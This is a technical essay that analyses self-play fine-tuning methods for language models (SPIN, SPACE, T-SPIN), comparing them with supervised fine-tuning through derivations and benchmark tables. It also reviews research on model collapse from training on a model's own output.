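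In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li and colleagues look for the reward whose best model makes the demonstrations most likely. As in SPIN's derivation, the best model is the one that maximizes reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a fixed reference model. The gradient is a term for human answers minus a term for the model's own. If a separate network computes the reward, the second term is necessary because it accounts for the constant that makes the model's probabilities add up to one. But Li and colleagues also describe an algorithm that needs less compute, with SPIN as a special case, in which the language model's own parameters define the reward. If the samples are drawn fresh from the current model, the second term then averages to zero, leaving only the SFT gradient.

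Their example of an advantage over SFT depends on a limit on the reward, which SPIN's scores don't have. In the example, three answers are equally likely under the reference model, and only the third appears in the data. SFT gives the third answer all the probability. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, the third answer can get at most e^(R/β)/(2 + e^(R/β)), which is 58% when R equals β, so the other two keep some probability.

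SFT also produces a judge much like SPIN's. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) defines its reward as the log ratio of an SFT model's probability to the pretrained model's, then uses that reward for reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues tested how often such log ratios favour the preferred answer in a separate preference dataset. The rate was 42.6% for SFT and 42.8% for one round of SPIN, both worse than chance. It rose to 55.6% when they generated new answers five times over the same amount of training. This result is a problem for the maximum-likelihood view, which predicts that fresher answers should make the method more like SFT.

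A separate judge can behave differently because it doesn't have to use all the information in the model's probabilities. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) train a small discriminator on a few features of each response and use it as a reward. They report improvements even in models already trained with SFT. Goodfellow's proof doesn't apply to this design because the proof requires the model to be its own classifier.

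### The evidence from more fine-tuning

The main experimental objection comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that one more pass of SFT lowered their starting model's average score, while one round of SPIN raised it. If SPIN were only SFT with extra noise, the scores should not have moved in opposite directions.

However, the two runs differed in more than their loss. The paper lists a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for SPIN but no rate for the extra SFT pass, and SFT commonly uses rates at least ten times higher. A high rate could disturb a model that had already settled, whatever the objective. Both methods reused data that the model had already seen, but the SFT pass used the full dataset of about 200,000 dialogues, while SPIN used 50,000 opening exchanges twice.

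The lower score also comes from the end of a full pass, and stopping earlier might have given a higher one. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SFT for three passes and found that the second and third added no more than one point. This supports their claim that further SFT would add little, but it also makes a drop in score seem less inevitable.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on a newer version of the same starting model, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters. They also trained all the parameters of Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model. Each row below gives an average over six benchmarks. The two papers use different scoring conventions.

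| Comparison | Before | More SFT | One round of SPIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues, 7B model | 58.14 | 57.23 | 60.80 |
| Li and colleagues, newer 7B model with LoRA | 59.48 | 59.86 | 60.13 |
| Li and colleagues, Pythia-1.4B | 37.27 | 37.27 | 37.35 |

The extra SFT no longer hurts performance, and SPIN's advantage shrinks from 3.57 points to 0.27 and 0.08. The starting model also matters. Using the same evaluation software, Li and colleagues measured 26.23 on GSM8K for the old version and 34.19 for the new one, both trained with SFT alone. Chen and colleagues' first SPIN round had reached 35.10, so a different SFT run produced most of that gain in maths, although the new version's average over all six benchmarks was slightly lower.

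Wang and colleagues offer the best recent evidence against this view. Two rounds of *SPACE* with 50,000 reference answers beat SFT with 200,000, and a second SFT pass over those answers barely helped. This is hard to explain if both methods extract the same information. But the comparison varies the amount of data and the number of passes along with the loss, so it can't isolate the effect of the loss.

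A matched comparison would start every run from the same checkpoint, with the same reference answers and the same number of passes over them. It would tune the learning rate separately for each method. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) instead standardises the settings for SFT and for a contrastive baseline that uses the initial model's samples as negatives. That is fair in one sense, but a rate that suits one loss may be poor for the other. The comparison would also need several random seeds and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint. Four runs would separate the mechanisms:

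- ordinary SFT;
- contrastive training with a new opponent and new answers at every step;
- contrastive training with an opponent frozen for a whole round;
- SFT with weights that shrink as each reference answer becomes more likely, and no generated answers.

Goodfellow's result predicts that the first two runs will match apart from noise. If the run with the frozen opponent does better than both, the fourth run will help show whether the shrinking weights are enough to explain the improvement. The most informative measure would be the log-probability of reference answers that the model hasn't seen. If SPIN scores higher than SFT on benchmarks but gives those answers a lower log-probability, its advantage does not come from a smaller KL(p_data ‖ p_θ).

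## The view that comparing pairs stalls near the goal

Wang and colleagues recently made two attempts to reproduce SPIN, and in both its scores rose for a few rounds and then fell. They attribute the decline to the form of the loss, which compares each human answer with one of the model's own and depends only on the difference between their scores. In *SPACE*, they argue that as the model improves, the two answers become alike, the difference vanishes and the loss becomes constant. Every setting of the parameters would then be optimal, so the parameters could drift in any direction. They make the same argument in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, and each paper proposes a fix.

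### Identical answers and identical distributions

The argument is correct for a pair of identical answers. One prompt in *SPACE* quotes a news story and asks which song the singer Liam Payne dedicated to his grandfather. After three rounds of training, the model's answer matched the reference word for word. If SPIN used that pair in the next round, both answers would have the same score under any model, so the loss would be log 2 and its gradient zero. This would do no harm, because the other pairs would still determine the update.

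Identical pairs are common only when a prompt has few plausible answers. When answers run to several sentences, two samples from the same distribution are almost never identical. Another prompt in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* asks for a thank-you card to an organisation that helped in a crisis. After three rounds, the model's card has much the same tone and layout as the reference but shares almost no sentences with it. SPIN's loss is constant over the whole dataset only if every prompt has a single answer and the opponent always gives it.

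In the more realistic case, the distributions match but the individual answers differ. The loss then can't fall below log 2, and only the unchanged model reaches that value. This follows from the symmetry argument that Chen and colleagues use for Theorem 5.2.

For example, suppose that people and the opponent both choose A and B equally often. An unchanged model has a loss of 0.693. At λ = 1, a model that has drifted to 80% A and 20% B has a loss of 0.805, so the right distribution still has the lower loss. At λ = 0.1, the drifted model's loss is only 0.694, so the minimum is very shallow, though still unique.

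The mistake may come from a wrong formula for SPIN's loss, which Wang and colleagues write in *SPACE* as ℓ(score of y) − ℓ(score of y′). If y and y′ have the same distribution, these two terms cancel on average for every model, as the argument requires. But SPIN applies ℓ to the difference between the scores, and because ℓ is curved, the average loss still depends on the model. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* has the correct formula but reaches the same conclusion by assuming that y′ = y.

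### The signal fades and the noise doesn't

Training does get harder near the goal, because samples are finite. At the start of a round, the gradient for one pair is proportional to ∇log p_θ(y) − ∇log p_θ(y′). Its average depends on how far the opponent is from p_data, so it shrinks as the model improves, but the random variation from pair to pair does not, because even two samples from the same distribution differ.

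A model with two possible answers and one parameter, the log-odds of A, shows how quickly this matters. A pair contributes +1 if the person says A and the opponent B, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if they agree. The average is the human probability of A minus the opponent's. If people choose A half the time, the numbers are as follows, with signs ignored:

| Opponent's probability of A | Average per pair (signal) | Standard error with 64 pairs (noise) | Signal ÷ noise | Pairs needed for a ratio of 2 |
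| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.080 | 3.7 | 18 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.088 | 0.57 | 800 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.088 | 0.11 | 20,000 |
| 50.1% | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.01 | 2,000,000 |

Halving the remaining error quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. A batch of 64, the size used in all these experiments, gives a clear direction at 80% and almost none at 51%. Even 50,000 pairs can't reliably reveal an error much smaller than 0.6 percentage points, despite there being only one parameter to estimate and every prompt providing information about it. A language model, by contrast, has billions of parameters and usually one human answer per prompt.

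The optimiser, RMSProp, makes this worse because it divides each gradient by its recent size, so the steps don't get smaller when the useful part of the gradient disappears. The model keeps moving at about the same speed in mostly random directions until the learning rate falls. This would look much like the wandering that Wang and colleagues describe.

Methods that don't compare pairs have this problem too. SFT has it with about half the variance, because it uses no generated answers. *SPACE* has it in the same form as SPIN, because with one generated answer per human answer, the two methods' gradients on the first step of a round differ only by the factor λ.

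The methods do differ in how strongly they pull the model back toward the right distribution once noise has moved it away. Reducing SPIN's λ from 1 to 0.1 makes this pull a hundred times weaker but the noise only ten times weaker. SPACE has no λ in its score, which amounts to fixing it at 1. In the example above, the drift to 80% raises SPACE's loss by 0.13, compared with 0.11 for SPIN at λ = 1 and 0.001 at λ = 0.1. For smaller drifts, SPACE and SPIN at λ = 1 impose practically the same penalty on average. So SPACE may well be more stable near the goal than SPIN with its usual settings, but a larger λ would give SPIN most of the same protection.

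### SPIN's unstable reruns

For their main comparison in *SPACE*, Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a base model with no previous SFT, on 50,000 UltraChat answers for five rounds. They averaged scores on ten benchmarks, the six that Chen and colleagues used plus harder tests of science, general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

| | SPIN, average of ten | SPACE, average of ten | SPIN, GSM8K | SPACE, GSM8K |
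| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 48.42 | 48.42 | 37.68 | 37.68 |
| After round 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 38.29 | 41.32 |
| After round 2 | 47.82 | 51.48 | 32.85 | 45.41 |
| After round 3 | 49.33 | 51.83 | 40.26 | 45.55 |
| After round 4 | 48.61 | 52.03 | 34.87 | 45.84 |
| After round 5 | 48.57 | 52.43 | 34.70 | 46.02 |

SPACE improves every round, while SPIN's average ends almost where it started. SPIN's score on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, rises and falls by five to seven points, and it alone accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in the average after round 3.

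The timing doesn't fit this explanation, though. A vanishing difference should hurt SPIN in later rounds, when its answers resemble the reference answers. Yet SPACE gained more than 40% of its final lead over SPIN in the first round, when the opponent was an untrained base model that answered the Liam Payne question with a numbered list of songs. When Wang and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, SPACE scored 40.49 on GSM8K after one round and SPIN scored 29.34. Something other than stalling near the goal must explain that eleven-point difference.

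The averages were also much closer on that second model, which SPIN was designed around. SPIN peaked at 48.25 after three rounds, when SPACE had 48.46. SPIN then fell to 47.26, while SPACE rose to 49.00.

The settings for SPIN are probably part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues damped their late rounds by raising λ, lowering the learning rate and including some answers from the previous opponent. Wang and colleagues give no λ for SPIN in either paper and don't mention raising it or lowering the learning rate. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, they used 50,000 generated answers in every round, so they left out the older ones. If they also kept λ at 0.1 and the learning rate constant, they used none of the three measures. Their first round also improved the zephyr model less, by 3.5 points on GSM8K against 8.3 for Chen and colleagues.

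We also don't know how much the scores vary by chance. The tables give one score per method and round, without error bars, and Wang and colleagues describe no repeat runs with other random seeds. Their two papers together give a rough idea. After two rounds of training from Mistral-7B, SPIN scored 32.85 on GSM8K in one paper and 39.67 in the other, a gap about as large as the swings within the first run.

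In the zephyr runs, the two papers report identical SPIN scores after round 3 on all eight benchmarks they share, which suggests that they used the same saved model at that point. Two rounds later, their scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, were 11.75 and 22.88. If both runs continued from one model, either the later training is extremely noisy or the settings differed. I expect that repeating SPIN with five seeds would show wide variation, and a single curve with swings this large doesn't establish a trend.

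Wang and colleagues also adapted two methods from preference training, IPO and SimPO, which depend on the difference between two answers. IPO sets a fixed target for the difference in scores and penalises the squared error. Its average stayed between 48.1 and 48.6 over five rounds. When the distributions match, the unchanged model is again the only minimiser of the loss, so the flat average doesn't support the claim that the loss has become constant.

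### When human answers become less likely

There is better evidence for another weakness of a loss on differences. The difference can grow while the human answer becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the model's own old answer falls even faster.

*SPACE* reports that in the first round of SPIN, the average log-probability of human answers fell while SPIN's loss improved. Each nat of that drop adds a nat to KL(p_data ‖ p_θ), the measure that SFT minimises. By that measure, SPIN was moving away from the human distribution on the reference answers.

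When both answers in a pair lose probability, other answers gain it. Suppose a model gives the human answer 10% of the time, its usual answer 60% of the time, and other answers 30% of the time. Training changes these to 8%, 20% and 72%. At λ = 1, the loss for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.35, even though the model is now less likely to give the human answer. Most of its answers are now ones that were not in the pair.

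Chen and colleagues give an example that looks much like this. A prompt gives two addresses in Bonn and asks whether they are the same place. The reference answer is no, and the starting model answers yes in almost the same words. After one round of training, the model still answers yes but adds a made-up story about the institute moving and changing its name. It answers no only after the second round. This is just one example, but it shows how a round of training can move a model away from its old answer without bringing it to the human one.

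Answers that share most of their words are especially prone to this because they depend on many of the same parameters. Write g for the gradient of the human answer's log-probability and g′ for that of the generated answer. A small step of plain gradient descent on one pair changes the human answer's log-probability in proportion to

‖g‖² − g · g′

The first term is the benefit of training on the human answer, and g · g′ is the harm from training against the other answer. When the two gradients point in similar directions and g′ is longer, the harm exceeds the benefit. At the start of a round, g′ averages to zero over fresh samples, so the harm does too, but later it doesn't. Pushing down the frozen opponent's answers then amounts to increasing KL(p_t ‖ p_θ), which rewards any move away from the old model, including moves that undo what it had already learned from people.

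The same effect occurs in preference training, where researchers call it likelihood displacement. Wang and colleagues cite four studies of the decline there and say that nobody had discussed it for self-play. The two settings are similar because DPO and SPIN use the same loss. But preference data is usually a fixed set of ranked answers, while SPIN generates new answers each round. If probability has shifted to bad answers, the next opponent will produce them, and training can then make them less likely. Displacement in SPIN therefore partly corrects itself, but this takes extra rounds.

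In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang and colleagues found that human answers had lower log-probabilities than generated ones in SPIN's second and third rounds, but not in its first. In nearly half of the second round's training pairs, the human answer had the higher score but the lower log-probability.

This finding is weak evidence, because a human answer can be less likely than a generated one without the model having failed. If the model matched p_data perfectly, both answers would come from the same distribution, and the human one would be less likely in half of all pairs. Length also matters, since each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability. A human answer that has become less likely than it was before training is evidence of failure.

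### Scoring each answer separately

SPACE replaces the comparison with two separate classifications. Let r(y) = log [p_θ(y|x)/p_t(y|x)], and let μ be the number of generated answers for each human answer. The loss is

−E_data[ log ( 1 / (1 + μe^(−r(y))) ) ] − μ E_t[ log ( 1 / (1 + e^(r(y′))/μ) ) ]

The fraction in the first average is the model's estimate of the probability that y is human, and the fraction in the second is its estimate of the probability that y′ is generated. Wang and colleagues set μ = 1 in their main experiments.

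The benefit is clearest after a decline has begun. Suppose the human answer's log-probability has fallen by 2 nats since the start of the round and the generated answer's has fallen by 6. The methods now push on the two answers with these weights, leaving aside SPIN's overall factor of λ:

| | Push up on the human answer | Push down on the generated answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPIN, λ = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
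| SPIN, λ = 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| SPACE | 0.88 | 0.002 |

With a small λ, SPIN keeps raising the probability of the human answer and lowering that of the generated one, but with λ = 1 it stops adjusting the pair. SPACE stops lowering the generated answer's probability and trains almost entirely on the human answer, much as SFT would. When the two answers are identical, SPACE's loss is lowest if the answer keeps the probability it had at the start of the round, so the pair is still useful for holding that probability steady.

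The measured scores are consistent with this. In SPACE's first round, Wang and colleagues found that human answers became more likely and generated ones less likely. In the next two rounds, the human scores fluctuated around zero while the generated scores continued to fall. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model exploring near an optimum. But the gap between the human and generated scores grew in every round. If the opponent had reached p_data, a classifier could separate the two kinds of answer only by memorising the training pairs. So either the model had not reached p_data or it was memorising.

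Two theorems support the method. The loss is lowest when p_θ = p_data (Theorem 2). Wang and colleagues prove this by adding a term that doesn't depend on θ, which turns the loss into an average KL divergence between the true probabilities of "human" and "generated" and the model's estimates of them. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero when p_θ = p_data. If the opponent already equals p_data, the next round leaves it unchanged (Theorem 3).

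Theorems 2 and 3 are both correct under the usual assumptions of unlimited data, a flexible enough model and a perfect optimiser. But Theorem 3 is a special case of Theorem 2, which holds for any opponent that gives every answer nonzero probability. Neither theorem distinguishes SPACE from SPIN at λ = 1, which also recovers p_data in one exact round and stays there. Wang and colleagues describe the theorems as a guarantee of stable convergence, but neither covers sampling noise, which is the main reason to expect instability near the goal.

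SPACE's advantage therefore more likely comes from its separate weights, and perhaps its effective λ of 1, than from avoiding a constant loss. Comparing SPACE with SPIN at λ = 1 would show how much the weights and λ each contribute.

### Adding answers from the initial model

The repair in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, called T-SPIN, keeps the comparison and adds another. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues generate an answer y₀ from the initial model and reuse it in every later round. The loss is the average of

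ℓ( α log p_θ(y|x) − α log p_θ(y′|x) ) + β ℓ( α log p_θ(y′|x) − α log p_θ(y₀|x) )

The part before the plus sign favours the human answer over the current opponent's. The part weighted by β, the history term, favours the current opponent's answer over the initial model's. Even if the human and current answers are identical, the history term still depends on θ. Wang and colleagues set α = 1 and β = 0.1, except in the first round, when β = 0 and y′ and y₀ come from the same model.

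T-SPIN also removes the opponent's probabilities from the score. Its derivation rewards entropy, or variety, instead of penalising distance from the opponent as SPIN's does. The best model's probabilities are then proportional to exp(score/α), so the score is α log p_θ. A higher score now always means a more likely answer, and training no longer requires a second model in memory.

Removing the opponent changes the target, however. Take the human comparison alone. As in SPIN, the best difference between the scores of A and B is the log density ratio of A minus that of B. But the score is now α log p_θ, so the exact update is

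p_(t+1)(y|x) ∝ [ p_data(y|x) / p_t(y|x) ]^(1/α)

At a fixed point p_(t+1) and p_t are the same distribution p, which gives p^α ∝ p_data/p, and therefore

p(y|x) ∝ p_data(y|x)^(1/(1+α))

The fixed point is a flattened version of the human distribution. At α = 1 it is proportional to the square root of p_data, so if people choose A over B 90% of the time, the model at the fixed point chooses A 75% of the time. The flattening is much stronger with a large vocabulary. Suppose each answer is a single token, and people use one token 99.9% of the time and 50,000 others equally often the rest of the time. At the fixed point, the model uses the usual token 12% of the time.

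Exact updates at α = 1 wouldn't reach even this point. If people choose A 90% of the time and the opponent chooses it 60% of the time, the next model chooses it 86% of the time and the one after that 60% again. If the opponent already equals p_data, the human comparison is lowest for a model that makes all answers equally likely. SPIN prevents this by including the opponent's probabilities in its score.

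Wang and colleagues prove the formula for the best model given a score and derive the gradient of the full loss, but they don't prove where the full loss has its minimum or whether p_data is a fixed point. In the two-answer case, p_data generally isn't a fixed point, even with the history term. If people and the current opponent choose A 90% of the time and the initial model chooses it 60% of the time, minimising the full loss with Wang and colleagues' settings gives a model that chooses A about 57% of the time. The fixed point is about 74%, barely different from the 75% without the history term.

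The trained models obviously don't behave like this. Their thank-you cards are fluent, so training must stop far short of the exact minimum. Wang and colleagues also found that average scores changed little when they varied α and β between 0.1 and 1.0, although the exact updates depend heavily on α. T-SPIN seems to work as a short push in a useful direction, and its results on ten benchmarks, two of them different from those in *SPACE*, are good:

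| From zephyr-7b-sft-full (38.56) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPIN | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN without the history term | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

SFT scored 40.65 when trained on the same 50,000 answers and 42.01 when trained on 200,000. Almost 90% of T-SPIN's total gain comes from GSM8K and IFEval, and the starting model scored only 2.76 on IFEval.

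The history term appears to help a great deal, but again the timing doesn't fit the vanishing-difference argument. Its whole advantage over the version without it arises in round 2, when the model still began its thank-you card with a list of questions to the user. The advantage then shrinks, and the version without the history term scores best in round 5 rather than collapsing late.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of T-SPIN that keeps all three answers but puts the opponent's probabilities back into the score. It did worse in every round, which is reasonable evidence that dropping those probabilities helps in practice. Including them gives every pair the same weight at the start of a round, whereas dropping them concentrates training on pairs in which the model's own answer is much more likely than the human one. In the invented Southampton example, where the log-probabilities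 were −60 and −40, the pair then starts with a loss of 20 instead of 0.69 and keeps nearly its full weight until the two log-probabilities are close.

In the rounds Wang and colleagues plotted, T-SPIN kept human answers more likely on average than generated ones. Displacement remains possible, because the loss still depends only on differences, so all the answers in a triplet can become less likely together. The gap also isn't evidence that the model matched the human distribution, since the two averages would be equal at p_data.

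## The view that learning from one's own output degrades a model

In every round of self-contrastive fine-tuning, the model trains on text it wrote itself. Studies of model collapse, in which models degrade as each one learns from the output of the last, suggest that this could harm the model. If the same degradation occurs in self-contrastive training, extra rounds will eventually make the model worse, whatever the loss function.

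In those studies, however, the model learns to imitate its own output. Self-contrastive training pushes the model away from that output and reuses the human answers in every round. Whether it also degrades the model depends on what caused the degradation in those studies.

### How imitation loses variety

The simplest example is a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which has only a mean and a variance. Each round draws n samples from the current Gaussian and fits a new one to them by maximum likelihood, which the next round then samples from. The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is, on average, (n − 1)/n times the variance of the distribution that produced them.

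Each generation treats the previous variance as the truth, so these factors multiply. After t generations, the expected variance is

σ² · [(n − 1)/n]^t

With n = 100, about 37% of the original variance remains on average after 100 generations. A few runs that keep much more variance raise that average, and the median run keeps only about 13%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant, but the variance in the median run still falls to about 36%. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that even with this correction the variance shrinks to zero with probability one. The expected squared distance from the original distribution also grows without limit, partly because the mean moves at random in every generation and nothing brings it back.

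Something similar happens with a list of possible answers. A good answer with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. An exact fit to a sample without it gives it zero probability, and no later generation can recover it. Shumailov and colleagues show that this process always ends with only one answer left, and that each answer's chance of being that one equals its original probability. The 1% answer therefore has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

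Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, summarise a proof by Xu and colleagues that treats repeated training on a model's own output as a random walk of the model's parameters. The size of each step is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the sample size at that generation. The total error stays bounded only if n grows faster than the number of generations, so that the squared steps add up to a finite sum.

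### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles. The model continued each block of 64 tokens with 64 tokens of its own, which produced a new dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on that dataset, used that generation to produce another dataset, and continued this way for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

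They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on no real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly.

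Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations produced more text to which the first model gave a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. So the models were making new errors as well as losing variety.

Besides finite samples, the way Shumailov and colleagues generated text was also a cause. They used beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations instead of drawing tokens at random. This removes much of the rare content before the next generation starts training. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the same effect for low temperatures and for top-p or top-k sampling with tight limits, which discards all but the most likely tokens.

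Each generation also started from a pretrained model rather than the previous generation's weights, so the damage could pass only through the text. Self-contrastive training continues from the previous round's weights, which can also carry errors forward.

### Keeping real data in the loop

The worst results come from throwing away the real data, which developers have little reason to do. *Learning from Synthetic Data*, by Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), contains an exact calculation of how much it helps to keep it. Imagine estimating an unknown mean from batches of data. The first batch is real, and each later batch is synthetic and centred on the latest estimate. If the average of one batch has a variance of 1, the variance of the estimate after 100 rounds is as follows:

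| Data used for the estimate | Variance after 100 rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Latest synthetic batch only | 100 |
| All batches, the first real and the rest synthetic | 1.63 |
| First real batch only | 1 |
| All batches, if every one were real | 0.01 |

Keeping every batch limits the damage, since the variance never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. But adding the synthetic batches still gives a worse result here than using the first batch alone.

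Adding fresh real data changes the result. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the variance falls in proportion to 1/t over t rounds, as it would with purely real data. Above half, it falls more slowly. At 90% synthetic, a thousand times as many rounds reduce the variance only about fourfold. Amin and colleagues also study classification, where the usual method, choosing the rule that makes the fewest errors on the data, can stop improving once more than half of the new labels are synthetic. They prove that other algorithms still succeed at any level of contamination if computing time is unlimited.

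In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) prove a more general result for models that train on a growing collection of real and synthetic data. If a share α of each new batch is real, the distance from the real distribution after t rounds is at most proportional to t^(−α), or to the rate at which the model learns from real data if that is slower. So the model converges with any constant share of real data, but perhaps extremely slowly. With α = 0.1, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many rounds. The theorem doesn't cover KL divergence or cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use.

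Their experiment is more encouraging than the bound. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter GPT model for 50 rounds, starting each round from the previous round's weights. Each round used about a million tokens, of which 0%, 10% or 100% came from Wikipedia articles, depending on the run. The previous round's model wrote the rest. With no real text, the variety of phrases fell almost to zero and perplexity on unseen articles got steadily worse. With 10% real text, most of the variety remained and perplexity kept improving. They also review earlier work by Briesch and colleagues, who found that language models stayed coherent when new real data arrived each round, but that their output still became less varied.

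Researchers disagree about whether a little real data is enough to prevent collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data don't stop it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the conditions that matter in earlier studies: the quality of the first model, the share of real data retained and the way the sample size changes. Researchers also use "collapse" for outcomes that differ greatly in severity, from a model that stops improving to one that can write about only one subject.

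Mixing real data into each round of training shrinks earlier errors, but the total error never vanishes if every round adds a new error of at least some fixed size. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyses this for diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. It shows that a share α of real data multiplies one measure of the accumulated error by (1 − α)² each round. After ten rounds, about 12% of an error remains if 10% of the data is real, and almost none remains if half is.

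Their second paper, *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), identifies such an error. Diffusion models normally stop just before removing all the noise because the last steps are numerically unstable. Each generation therefore learns from slightly blurred samples and blurs them again, even if training is otherwise perfect. The models converge to a mixture of the real data at different levels of blur. More real data brings this mixture closer to real data blurred once, but only reducing the blur over successive generations removes the problem.

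### Imitating samples and rejecting them

All these theorems assume that the next model fits its predecessor's samples, alone or mixed with real data. Self-contrastive training instead uses those samples as negative examples. An exact SPIN round removes the old model's error at λ = 1 and halves it on a log scale at λ = 2. Suppose a Gaussian model has the right mean but only 37% of the human variance, as in the example above. Three exact rounds at λ = 2 raise its variance to 54%, then 70%, then 82% of the human value, whereas under imitation the variance would have kept shrinking.

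The experiments with *SPACE* support this distinction. SPACE also trains on the model's own answers in every round, yet its average score rose five times in a row. So a model can train on its own output for at least five rounds without getting worse on benchmarks, and the falling scores in the SPIN reruns must have some other explanation. T-SPIN fits the distinction less cleanly. Its history term favours the current opponent's answers over the initial model's, which is a mild form of imitation, so the argument from model collapse applies more directly to that term. Its scores also kept rising for five rounds.

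Three sources of damage could still carry over to self-contrastive training: finite samples, truncated sampling and errors that remain in the weights.

The limited number of samples matters mainly for the human answers. If the opponent happens not to produce a good answer, training just doesn't make that answer less likely in that round. But with one reference answer per prompt, most good answers never appear among the references, and when the model writes one of them, training treats it as a mistake. More rounds can't correct this, because every round uses the same references.

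Still, this error doesn't have to grow. Suppose the classifier overestimates the log density ratio of some answer by ρ in every round, relative to the other answers. The model stops changing when the estimated ratio is the same for every answer, which happens when the log-probability of this answer is too high by ρ. The scale λ affects how the model approaches that point, but not where it is. Under pure imitation, the same error would add another ρ to the log-probability in every round.

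Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes a model's distribution sharper than the human one if the model imitates its own samples, but flatter if it learns to tell them from human text. Suppose people choose A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the model samples its answers at a temperature of 0.7, which raises each answer's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results. A model that starts at 80% A and imitates its own samples moves to 88%, 94% and then 98% over three rounds. In self-contrastive training, the classifier compares human answers with the sharpened samples, so the fixed point is where the two match. The model's underlying probabilities are then 73% A and 27% B, which sampling at 0.7 turns into 80% and 20%.

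This helps if people later use the model at the same temperature, but at a temperature of 1 they would get more variety than the human data contain. The example also treats each answer as a single choice, whereas real systems apply the temperature to each token separately, so the correction would be less exact.

The effect of carrying weights over from earlier rounds is harder to analyse. With exact optimisation the starting weights make no difference, but real training stops well before the optimum. If a round damages the model's answers to the training prompts, the next opponent produces those bad answers and training can make them less likely. Damage that doesn't affect those answers isn't corrected this way. For example, a model that loses some general knowledge while learning to chat may never produce a sample that reveals the loss. This could explain the slight drop that Chen and colleagues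 reported on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, although the drop was under one point.

### Using the damage as a signal

Some researchers deliberately train a model on its own output to find out which way it degrades, then move it in the opposite direction. In *Neon*, Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025) do this for image generators. They start with a model whose parameters are θ, briefly fine-tune it on its own images to get a worse model θ_s, and then calculate

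θ_new = θ − w(θ_s − θ)

where w is a positive number that sets how far to go. The method needs no real images beyond those used for the original training.

With a strong ImageNet model, Neon lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance from 1.28 to 1.02, using 0.36% more training compute. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The ImageNet model generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. Neon also worked with diffusion models and other designs, in some cases with only 1,000 generated images.

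A model can improve without new information about the real world because its sampler doesn't follow the model's distribution exactly. If it did, the average gradient on the samples would be zero and the fine-tuning updates would be only noise. But image generators usually favour high-probability images, so fine-tuning on their output shifts the model further toward what it already produces most. Reversing this shift, as Neon does, gives rarer images more probability. Alemohammad and colleagues prove that this reduces the error on real data when the model is already good and the sampler's bias points in a suitable direction. They predict that with a sampler that favours rare images, Neon would do harm and ordinary fine-tuning on the samples would help.

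Whether moving away from its own samples helps a model also depends on the direction of its existing error. In the 80-to-20 example, with sampling at a temperature of 0.5, a model that chooses A 90% of the time produces samples with 99% A, so moving away from them brings it closer to people. A model that chooses A only 70% of the time produces samples with about 84% A. Moving away from those makes the model worse, and imitating them for a short time would make it better. Neon has no human data to tell these two cases apart, so a major advantage of self-contrastive training is that it brings the human answers back each round.

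Later work strengthens the case that how the samples are used matters more than where they come from. Batsell, Walker and Baraniuk (2026), in *Improving Generative Model Self-Training with Geometrically Modified Outputs*, fine-tuned an image model on 30,000 of its own images and found that its output then varied in far fewer independent ways. When they exaggerated the dominant features of such images before using them as negative examples in Neon, the results improved further. In one model, a standard measure of variety fell by 0.007, but a version less sensitive to outliers rose by 0.021.

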